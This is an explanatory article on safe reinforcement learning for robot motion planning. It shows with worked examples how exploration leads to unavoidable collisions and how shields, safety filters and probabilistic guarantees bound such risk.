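# Safety of Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning: How Exploration Causes Unsafe Trajectories and How They Can Be Bounded

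## Motion planning, reinforcement learning and what counts as a safe trajectory

Motion planning is the problem of finding a movement that brings a robot to its goal without hitting anything or exceeding its limits on speed, acceleration or force. Control theorists have also used the term for steering a vehicle where there are no obstacles. LaValle (2020), in *Terms from control theory*, a section of his planning textbook, reserves it for problems that involve avoiding obstacles, which is the usual sense in robotics. Many movements will normally meet these requirements, so a planner also needs a way to rank them. *Kinodynamic Planning*, an encyclopedia entry on planning under physical limits, lists the common criteria as least time, least energy, most safety or a weighted mixture of these. In a mixture, a large enough gain in time can outweigh a loss in safety, and much of the work on safe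 learning tries to keep safety out of this trade-off.

Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour by trial and error. A classical planner calculates a trajectory from a map and equations of motion, whereas a robot that learns by reinforcement acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin et al., 2025) identifies learning directly from results as the main advantage, because it allows the method to improve on human driving, which imitation learning would only copy. Trial and error also creates the danger, because a robot that must try things in order to learn will sometimes try things that end in a collision.

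### A cart, a wall and a score

A one-kilogram cart on a straight rail with a wall at the end can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The cart's state is its distance to the wall and its speed. Ten times a second, a controller chooses an action, here a force between −1 newton (full braking) and +1 newton (full push). The transition rule gives the next state from the current state and the action. Often it gives only a set of probabilities, because rails are slippery and motors imprecise. After each step the cart receives a reward, such as one point whenever it is at a mark near the wall and a small deduction for every step it takes to get there. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, now usually a neural network, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

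Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected total reward. This total usually discounts future rewards and is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the current reward and γ is between 0 and 1. Many algorithms estimate the total separately for each action in each state. The estimate for an action the cart has never tried is a guess, so a learner that always took the action with the best estimate might never find out that a longer push reaches the mark sooner. The learner therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Plain exploration is close to random, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that a plain learner carries out undesirable actions many times before it learns to avoid them.

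A learner can avoid exploration by training on existing data. But Li and colleagues explain that its estimates then become unreliable wherever the new policy departs from the recorded behaviour. This is a problem because the training is meant to produce a policy that differs from that behaviour.

### What the learner chooses

The cart's learner chooses a force, while other robots rely more on conventional controllers. This difference matters for safety because, as *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) notes, exploration happens in the action space. At first, the learner will choose poorly among whatever actions are available to it.

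At the lowest level, the action is a motor command or something near it. Most four-legged robots in that survey learn target angles for their joints, and a simple spring-like controller turns each target into a torque. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, compared four kinds of command on an arm that picks up and pushes a block. Joint velocities gave the smoothest motion and the best results on the real arm. The team trained the policies in simulation, where exploration can't damage anything, and cut the picking policy's velocity commands to a fifth of their scale when they moved it to the real arm. Simulation removes the danger of exploration as long as all the learning happens there. It helps less when a robot keeps learning on hardware or when real physics differs from the simulation.

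One level up, the learner picks an intermediate goal. The underwater vehicle in *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) has two policies. One uses sonar and camera data to choose a nearby position and heading, and the other chooses the thrust meant to get the vehicle there. A learner may also set the parameters of a whole trajectory, such as the final speed and sideways shift of a lane change. A safety check can then evaluate the entire movement before the robot starts it, which it cannot do from a single force alone.

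### Not colliding now, and being able not to collide

A state is allowed if it satisfies the safety constraints at that moment, which for the cart means not touching the wall. A trajectory can be unsafe even if every state so far has been allowed, because momentum can make a later collision unavoidable. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a wall and heading towards it at 100 kilometres per hour. The vehicle is still in an allowed state, but no action can prevent the crash.

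So we also need the notion of a recoverable state, from which at least one sequence of actions keeps the robot in allowed states from then on. Fraichard and Asama (2004) called allowed states that fail this test *inevitable collision states*, and their definition covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones. For the cart, full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. A state is recoverable when the stopping distance is smaller than the gap to the wall.

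Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and the learner pushes at full force. After one tenth of a second, the cart has 1.85 metres left and needs 1.28 to stop. After a second push, it has 1.68 metres left and needs 1.45. After a third, it has 1.51 metres left and needs 1.62, so a collision is certain even though no constraint has been violated yet. A learner penalised only on contact gets no signal of the mistake until the cart hits the wall more than a second later.

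Few robots are this simple. A robot moving in two dimensions can swerve as well as brake. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane flying into a branching cave. A collision may be inevitable from every position inside, however far from the rock, and therefore also from positions outside where the aeroplane can no longer avoid the entrance. He concludes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state belongs to the region of inevitable collision. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) computed this region for one case, mobile robots among static obstacles. But *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes most approximations as either too cautious or without a proper guarantee.

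Engineers therefore tend to work with only part of the full set of recoverable states. They choose a safe region in advance, which is a set of states from which a known backup controller keeps the robot in allowed states indefinitely. The backup controller can be very simple. For the cart, braking and then staying put is enough, and the safe region could be as small as the states in which the cart is already stationary and clear of the wall. Any state from which the cart can surely reach that region is also recoverable, and engineers don't have to compute the remaining recoverable states.

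"Surely" has to allow for error, so the check uses a reachable set, which is all the states the robot could be in at a given time under every error and disturbance the designer allows for. If the cart's motor may deliver a fifth more or less force than the controller orders, the reachable set after the second push already contains states from which the weakened brakes cannot stop the cart in time. A check that allows for this error must reject the second push, while one that assumes the motor is exact would not reject a push until the third. Nearly every system that offers a proof has to be more restrictive in this way to be robust to error.

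Moving obstacles, especially people, cause a different problem for the definition. A robot may be unable to guarantee "no collision from now on", because it can't stop someone determined to walk into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) instead requires that the robot not be to blame for any collision. One version of this is passive safety, which requires the robot to be at rest if a collision occurs. The paper points out that a robot may satisfy passive safety by stopping in the path of something that can no longer avoid it. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, by Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, found that under the stricter notion, so many states in a crowd might be inevitable collision states that the robot would have to stop and wait far too often, so it accepts a certain probability of collision instead.

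### The induction

Most of the proofs in this field use the same short argument. The robot starts in a recoverable state, and at every step it may take only actions after which every state in the reachable set is also recoverable. The robot is therefore in a recoverable state after one step and, by the same reasoning, after any number of steps. Since all recoverable states are allowed states, no violation ever occurs.

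The argument also needs a permitted action to exist at every step. The set of all recoverable states guarantees one, because a state is recoverable if some way of acting keeps the robot in allowed states from then on, and the first action leads to a state from which the rest still works. A smaller set guarantees one only if each state in it has an action that keeps the robot inside the set, a property that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents as control invariance. A set drawn by hand around "obviously fine" states will often lack this property.

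Krasowski and colleagues give the version that a computer can use. Their check approves an action only if every state it could lead to is allowed and has at least one approved action. At the last step of an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish), the states only need to be allowed. The check may reject a harmless action, but it must never approve a harmful one. The learner need not follow the backup controller or any particular plan, and it may take a different approved action each time it passes through the same state, so the argument is compatible with exploration.

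A component that checks the learner's actions in this way is called a shield, or a safety filter in control theory. Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by how they correct the learner. Action replacement substitutes a safe action for one that fails the check, such as full braking in place of the cart's third push. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the learner's choice, which would reduce that push from 1 newton to just under 0.37 if the motor were perfect. Action masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions.

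### Three strengths of protection

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses no such check. The weakest and most common protection is a penalty in the reward, or a limit on the average of some cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below what its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A cost limit suits this problem because the car can offset high energy use on one stretch of road by using less on the next, but it cannot offset a collision by driving safely afterwards.

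These methods need no model of the robot, and they can work well. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping its hips too low. An ordinary algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their own method once the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no way to know it beforehand. In their drone experiment, raising the penalties made training unstable. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the policy learns to avoid violations by committing them, so the penalty offers the least protection early in training, when the policy is worst.

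A high-probability guarantee is a proof that the chance of any violation over the whole run stays below a chosen number. It suits cases where the designer cannot put a firm limit on the errors but can describe them statistically. One way to do this is with a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Some unsafe actions may still occur, and the guarantee may not hold if the statistical assumptions are wrong.

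A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation can occur as long as the stated assumptions hold. The induction gives one when the reachable sets contain everything the robot might do. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the robot and its surroundings, though it may be much simpler than the real system. They say the approach does not apply where no such model exists. Even with a hard guarantee, a cart with worn brakes can still hit the wall if the proof assumed good ones. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) observe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stricter constraints also tend to reduce reward.

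The survey also records when each method's guarantee applies. Algorithms based on cumulative costs are typically designed to be safe once learning has converged, while those that constrain every step more often guarantee safety during training too. Only a guarantee that covers training is of much use for exploration on a real robot.

### Risk per step and risk per run

Safety probabilities need a unit of time, and it is easy to overlook which unit a paper uses. An episode of ten seconds with fifty decisions a second, as in the humanoid experiments of Mestres and colleagues, has 500 steps. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of completing the episode without one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a per-step limit that sounds strict can still allow a violation in almost every episode.

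A limit on an average is looser still. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) replace the limit on the whole episode with one on the average probability of being safe over its steps, because a learner can optimise that with standard methods. They state that meeting this limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a policy that spends four steps of every 500-step episode inside an obstacle never completes a safe episode, even though it is safe 99.2% of the time.

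The standard way to limit the risk of a whole episode through the risks of its steps is Boole's inequality, or the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the risk of an N-step episode at or below δ, it is enough to keep the sum of the step risks at or below δ, for example by limiting each to δ/N. For a 1% limit over 500 steps, that is one in 50,000 per step. The inequality doesn't require the events to be independent, so it appears in many proofs, but it can be very conservative. If a humanoid falls in one episode out of a hundred and then lies on the floor for 400 steps, the true risk per episode is 1%. The step risks sum to 4, because every step on the floor counts as unsafe, and this is useless as an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

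Mestres and colleagues used the per-step budget anyway. Learning tended to stall when they gave the learner the whole-episode limit directly, possibly because feedback once per episode is too sparse.

Risk also accumulates across training episodes, so a policy with a 1% risk of crashing per episode will crash about ten times in a thousand episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove a per-episode bound for their method. With high probability, every policy during training exceeds its limit by no more than a margin for estimation error, but confidence in this bound falls in proportion to the number of policy updates. Their experiments did not meet all the theorem's conditions, including the required number of trial episodes per update. Even with every condition met, the theorem would only limit how often the robot crashes while it learns. A robot that must not crash even once during training needs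 a bound on the total risk over all its episodes.

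## A braking car without protection: how exploration makes trajectories unsafe

A car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 12 metres away. Every half second, a learner picks an acceleration between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s², and the car holds it until the next decision. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes v²/10 metres. The car therefore needs 10 metres to stop and has 2 metres to spare, so its state is recoverable.

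At acceleration a, the car covers 5 + a/8 metres in the next half second and reaches a speed of 10 + a/2. It can still stop in time only if

5 + a/8 + (10 + a/2)²/10 ≤ 12.

This simplifies to a² + 45a + 120 ≤ 0, which holds only for values of a below about −2.85. The other values make up 69% of the range, so a learner that chooses uniformly at random has a 69% chance of making a crash unavoidable in one step. No choice causes a crash during that step, because even at full acceleration the car covers only 5.25 metres.

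| First action (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | If the car then brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 7.5 | 7.63 | 5.63 | stops 2 m short |
| −3 | 8.5 | 7.38 | 7.23 | stops 0.15 m short |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | hits at 5.5 m/s |
| +2 | 11 | 6.75 | 12.1 | hits at 7.3 m/s |

A car that coasts for one step and then does everything right still hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. A random learner that gets through the first step safely is still likely to fail in the second. After a first action of −3, only second actions below about −4.79 are safe, which rules out 97% of the range. Even after full braking, 59% of second actions are unsafe, so the chance of getting through both steps is at most about 13%.

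*Formal verification* tools use a conservative test, which assumes that the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can for its whole reaction time and only then brakes. A robot controller in *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)* (2022) must pass a test of this kind before it may steer or accelerate. For the car, the test requires a distance of 17.35 metres. Every action is safe for one step beyond that distance, and no action is safe below 10 metres.

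Real traffic produces similar situations. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving models, inserts objects into the paths of recorded drives. At a look-ahead time of half a second, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22% of the samples from one dataset and 28% from the other. At the longer look-ahead times, braking was always enough.

### Where the bad choices come from

The 69% figure applies to a learner with no prior training, which is how training often starts. In the experiments in *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026), every learner first took 1,000 uniformly random actions to collect data.

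Training improves the policy, but many algorithms still add random noise to its output so that the robot keeps exploring. Suppose the car's policy has learned to brake at −4 m/s², which is safe, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m/s². About one decision in eight will still be above −2.85 m/s², which means weaker braking.

Noise can also damage a robot that never touches anything. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried ordinary noise, drawn anew at each step, on a robot neck moved by four tendons. They had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons and would have broken them. The team had already limited the force on each tendon, so the damage came from the sequence of commands rather than from any single one.

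One remedy is to make successive random pushes similar. López and Cruz drove a simulated arm with noise alone and found that its jerk, or how abruptly successive commands changed, fell from 2.35 with independent noise to 0.12 with strongly correlated noise. Smoother commands are easier on the motors, but pushes that keep pointing the same way also carry the robot further. On average, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point rose from 24.5 to 61.4 centimetres, and such noise can drive an arm to the edge of its workspace. It does nothing to keep a robot away from obstacles, and for the car it could mean several steps in a row without enough braking.

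Other bad choices are deliberate, because many exploration methods assume that an untried action might turn out to be excellent. Suppose the learner knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 8 m/s². If it assumes 8, coasting looks safe, since the car would need 6.25 metres to stop and would have 7. But the brakes actually deliver 5, so the car needs 10 metres and crashes. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) therefore combines optimism about reward with pessimism about safety.

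Pessimism can reduce performance, and it doesn't always improve safety. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), more pessimism made the learner keep to its safety constraint more reliably, while less pessimism gave better performance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated aircraft that had to avoid another plane. Pessimistic estimates kept it on an imperfect route that it had flown often, because less familiar routes looked riskier than they were.

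Even without optimism, a learner can go wrong if its model of the car is inaccurate. If the model assumes a braking limit of 5 m/s² but the true limit is 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, and a collision was already unavoidable at the start. Errors also grow with the length of a prediction, because the model uses each predicted state as the input for the next. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that a car never needs to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop, which is 2 seconds here. This limits how far errors can grow, but the planning horizon cannot be much shorter. With a horizon of 1 second, the planner would approve coasting even if its model were perfect, because the collision comes 1.4 seconds after the decision.

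The same delay makes it hard to learn from a crash. A car that coasts too long before braking fully will hit the obstacle while it is braking. Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates the total reward of each action in each state, passes the crash penalty back one step at a time. It therefore lowers its estimate for full braking first, although braking was the right action by then, and lowers its estimate for coasting only after further updates.

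Brorholt and colleagues built a test with a much longer delay, in which the learner chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. Shields with a look-ahead of up to 75 steps made no difference, and the final policy still had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the chance fell to zero.

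### Small risks over a long training run

If training has reduced the car's risk to one violation in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one violation over 50,000 decisions is still 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or 99.3%, and the expected number is five. At two decisions a second, 50,000 decisions take about seven hours of driving. A training run of this length isn't long, since the tasks of López and Cruz took between 20,000 and a million steps.

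The calculation assumes constant risk and independent decisions. A learner that improves takes larger risks at the start and smaller ones later. If the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, a violation is certain given unlimited time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) therefore often states probabilistic guarantees for a limited period, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

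### Why a penalty does not bound the number of crashes

The obvious response is to make crashes expensive. Thomas and colleagues calculated how expensive they have to be if the learner receives −C at every step after a crash, for ever. An optimal policy will avoid all crashes if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the greatest number of steps between a crash becoming unavoidable and the crash itself. At speeds up to 10 metres per second, H is 4 for the car. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, C only has to exceed 0.041, which adds up to a discounted total of about 4.1 points. This is slightly more than the car could earn in the four steps before it crashes.

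So the required penalty can be quite small. But this result describes the optimal policy, which a learner reaches only at the end of training, if at all. Until then, as Thomas and colleagues note, a learner without a model typically has to commit violations before it learns to avoid them, and a larger penalty doesn't prevent the first one.

Penalties can also fail to make the final policy safe. Brorholt and colleagues used a strong penalty to train an ordinary Q-learner to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. After training, 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The researchers explain that the frequent rewards outweighed the rarer penalties in the learner's estimates.

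A reward that gives earlier warning does help. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) added a reward term based on an artificial potential field, which treats obstacles as if they repelled the robot. All 30 learners with this term eventually stopped colliding in tests, half of them by the first test at 15,000 steps and the last at 105,000. Without it, 9 of 30 were still colliding at 150,000 steps. At the end, the learners with the term reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for those without it. Even with the term, learners had to train for thousands of steps before tests showed that they had stopped colliding.

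### Why a limit on average cost still permits crashes

A limit on average cost has a different weakness, which is that a policy can meet it and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. A policy with a budget of 25 per episode incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

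They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with this budget. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average cost, so the result is evidence against the algorithms as well as the criterion. The clearest evidence against the criterion comes from an algorithm called CPO, which met the limit on one task with an average cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

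Stricter constraints did not solve the problem in navigation among many hazards, because the robots more or less stopped doing the task before their worst episodes came within budget. On two simulated running and hopping tasks, however, several methods controlled the worst episodes without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

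Even a formal safety guarantee may apply only on average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy used during training keeps its expected cost within the limit, but a single trajectory may still exceed it. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safety in expectation is not enough to avoid collisions. A possible solution is to turn the remaining cost budget into a limit on each action, as in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which makes the method similar to a shield.

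### Violations counted in experiments

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares learners with and without a shield in small grid worlds based on MiniGrid, a popular set of test environments. In one, the learner had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. On average over five runs, the unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while the shielded learners had only a few violations.

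A rough calculation suggests why a learner might settle for this. If each step of delay reduces the value of the goal by 1%, a two-step detour lowers the expected return by about 0.02 points. A 1% risk of falling into the lava lowers it by the same amount, because a learner that falls loses the goal's point and also receives the penalty. With these rewards, accepting a risk smaller than 1% to avoid the detour is the better policy.

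In the second grid world, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal, and getting caught carried the same penalty of 1 point. The unprotected learner never learned to avoid the adversary effectively. Its reward stayed low, and the number of times the adversary caught it rose steadily.

Other experiments gave similar results. Krasowski and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to stabilise a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with ten runs each. The unprotected learners still violated the safety constraints after their performance had levelled off. In a car-racing task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an unprotected learner spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Its reward was for racing and not specifically for staying off the grass, so this figure is best read as the effect of leaving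 safety out of the objective altogether.

### Could the robot do its crashing in simulation?

All of these violations happened in simulation and harmed nobody, so one could reasonably conclude that robots should make their mistakes there and that exploration needs no further protection.

Current practice strongly supports this objection. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for up to 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on a single graphics card. At 50 decisions a second, 200 million steps would take a real robot 46 days without a break. Simulated crashes are also useful for training. *SEA-Nav* (2026) returned a simulated four-legged robot to a point about two seconds before each collision, so that it could practise the difficult moment repeatedly. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), falling is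 the task itself. A simulated humanoid learned by trial and error to fall with less damage, and the policy then worked on real robots. The paper's introduction describes transferring simulated skills to real humanoids as easier than ever before.

For many skills, simulation is the right place to start, but a policy can satisfy a safety constraint there and break it on the real robot. As and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They first used domain randomisation, the standard method, which varies properties such as friction during training so that the policy does not depend on one simulator's exact settings. The resulting policies met the safety constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on both machines. The race car often overshot its target.

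Their own method adds a cost wherever differently configured simulators predict different next states. Policies trained this way met the constraint on both machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. This shows that better simulation training can close some of the gap. Still, the trials were few, the constraint was again a limit on expected cost, and the proof assumes that the mismatch between the simulators and reality is bounded.

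Task performance can drop as well. The dexterous hand in *UniBYD* (2025) succeeded in more than 95% of attempts in simulation but only 62% on the real robot, even though the researchers started it in exactly the same pose as in simulation. A gap of this size gives engineers a reason to continue training on hardware, although a failed grasp isn't necessarily a safety violation.

*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) used hardware training to refine a humanoid's walking policy learned in simulation and to teach a second skill from scratch. The paper warns that exploration can produce unexpected and dangerous actions that easily upset a humanoid's balance. Laboratories therefore usually hang such robots from a fixed gantry, which limits where they can move and what data they can collect. For some machines, a good simulator is hard to build. Raffin and colleagues trained their tendon-driven neck directly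 on the hardware because accurate models of it are slow to compute and rest on assumptions that may not hold.

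## A shield computed from a finite model

A robot that explores on real hardware needs a check on its actions as it learns. This check is simplest when the robot and its surroundings have finitely many possible states, because a computer can then examine all of them before training starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such a check, called a shield, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They do this by solving a game in which the environment plays against the robot.

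### From a safety rule to a game

The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The operator G means "at every step", so G(not collision) forbids all collisions. The logic can also express rules about order and duration. In one of the team's grid worlds, the robot may drive over a bomb but must not stay on it for more than two steps in a row. An algorithm translates each rule into a safety automaton, which records the part of the past that matters for the rule. For the bomb rule, the automaton counts consecutive steps on the bomb and enters an error state at the third.

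When a rule sets how long an action must last, a shield may have to intervene well before the system becomes unsafe. The paper's running example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and there may be no outflow, so the tank can gain 6 litres before the controller is allowed to close the valve. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Similarly, if a robot can't abandon a manoeuvre halfway, its shield must check the whole manoeuvre before allowing it to start.

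The model of the environment, called an abstraction, can leave out most details, but anything that can really happen must also be possible in the model. In the team's driving test, a simulated car moved through an area of 480 by 480 pixels, and the shield received only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees in each step, so its tightest turn had a radius of about 23 pixels, which left room to turn away.

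The automaton and the abstraction together define the game. The robot's controller picks an action, and the environment can respond in any way the abstraction allows, including ways that lead to a violation. A state is winning if the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. Winning states are therefore recoverable states, except that the controller must handle the environment's possible responses instead of errors in the cart's motor.

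### The algorithm on five cells

Suppose a warehouse robot shares a corridor of four cells with a forklift. A bay next to cell 1 is too narrow for the forklift. At each step, the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and then the forklift does the same. They must never be in the same cell. The robot has five possible positions and the forklift has four, which gives 20 states, including four collisions.

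The algorithm starts with the other 16 states and deletes losing states in rounds. Each round deletes every state in which, whatever the robot does, the forklift can cause a collision or a transition to a state deleted in an earlier round. The algorithm stops when a round deletes nothing.

Round 1 deletes only the state with the forklift in cell 3 and the robot trapped in cell 4, the dead end. Round 2 deletes the two states with the forklift in cell 2 and the robot in cell 3 or 4. From these states, the robot can avoid an immediate collision by moving to cell 4 or staying there, but the forklift can then move to cell 3 and trap it. Round 3 deletes the three states with the forklift in cell 1 and the robot in cell 2, 3 or 4, and round 4 deletes nothing.

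| Robot's position | Forklift in 1 | Forklift in 2 | Forklift in 3 | Forklift in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | winning | winning | winning | winning |
| Cell 1 | collision | winning | winning | winning |
| Cell 2 | deleted in round 3 | collision | winning | winning |
| Cell 3 | deleted in round 3 | deleted in round 2 | collision | winning |
| Cell 4 | deleted in round 3 | deleted in round 2 | deleted in round 1 | collision |

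The ten remaining states are called the winning region. Whether a state belongs to it depends on more than the distance between the robot and the forklift. When the robot is in cell 3 and the forklift is in cell 4, they are adjacent, but the robot can still retreat to the bay in time. The state with the robot in cell 4 and the forklift in cell 1 is outside the region even though they are as far apart as the corridor allows, because the forklift is between the robot and its only refuge. A rule such as "keep two cells apart" would wrongly exclude the first state and allow the second.

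The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a winning state. When the robot is in cell 1, it may take any action if the forklift is in cell 4, but it must enter the bay if the forklift is in cell 2. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the time needed to find the losing states grows in proportion to the size of the game.

### Correctness and least interference

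Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields are correct, meaning that the robot never violates the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They prove this by applying the familiar induction to the winning region.

Least interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation through behavior the model allows. A real environment that behaved this way would fit the model and everything observed so far, so no shield with the same information could safely allow the action. Which actions must be blocked therefore depends on the model, and a cruder model leads to more blocking. For example, the shield treats a forklift driver who would always stop for a robot as a pursuer unless the model excludes pursuit.

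The shield can remove unsafe actions before the learner chooses (action masking) or replace an unsafe choice afterwards (action replacement). Masking needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions, while replacement works with any algorithm and even with a policy that has finished training. With replacement, the learner can also rank several actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. The shield has to stay on after training because the learner may never stop proposing unsafe actions.

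The team tested their shields in simulation on a desktop computer. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for a 9×9 grid world with bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15×9 grid world with a moving opponent, 2 seconds for the car, and less than a second for the water tank, whose game has 602 states. In both grid worlds, only unshielded learners had episodes with a negative reward. Only one learner found the best path in the larger grid world. It ranked three actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected its choice. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's performance.

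The absence of violations follows from the proof if the model is correct, and the grid-world models were exact. The effect on learning is more informative because the proof doesn't cover it. Shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test. However, crashes also reduced the learner's reward in the grid worlds and the driving test, so safety and performance rarely conflicted there.

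### Allowing some risk

Safety and performance conflict in the corridor. A robot that starts in the bay can never get past cell 2, so a parcel in cell 4 will stay there even if the forklift comes by only once a day.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replaced the hostile environment with probabilities, which they estimated by watching how the other vehicles or players move. For each action a, their software calculates a risk v(a). This is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the robot takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if

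δ · v(a) ≤ v_min,

where v_min is the risk of the safest action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At δ = 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits all of them.

The safest action always passes this test, so the robot has a permitted action even where every action is dangerous. A fixed limit on risk, such as 1%, might leave it with none. The software of Pranger and Könighofer uses a fixed limit and falls back on the least risky actions when none meet it. Their lava experiment used limits of 1% and 0.1%, so the few falls among shielded learners were to be expected.

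Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated forklift that collected packages among other forklifts. Without a shield, it succeeded in 16% of its training episodes. Protecting the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and protecting eight raised it to 71%. In the game *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots while ghosts chase it, the shield looked ten steps ahead. It raised the share of wins from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost, but only from 1% to 7% in a larger maze with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the learner never won, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. The researchers explain that looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

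Under the relative test, if the safest action carries no risk, v_min is zero and the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above zero. Staying in the bay carries no risk, so this shield would also stop the robot from fetching the parcel.

### What a threshold guarantees over a whole run

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Adapted to a robot, the example is a route that ends at a crossing with an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. The route has two optional shortcuts before the crossing, each with a further 10% risk. At either one, the risk is 19% if the robot takes the shortcut and is careful afterwards, compared with 10% if it skips the shortcut. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits the shortcut, because 19% is less than twice 10%. But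 a robot that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The calculation for each shortcut assumes that the robot will be careful from then on, but the shield does not ensure this.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the same weakness in shields with a fixed limit and accepts it. It considers the alternative of restricting the robot for earlier risks, even ones that turned out well, but describes such methods as conservative and hard to compute.

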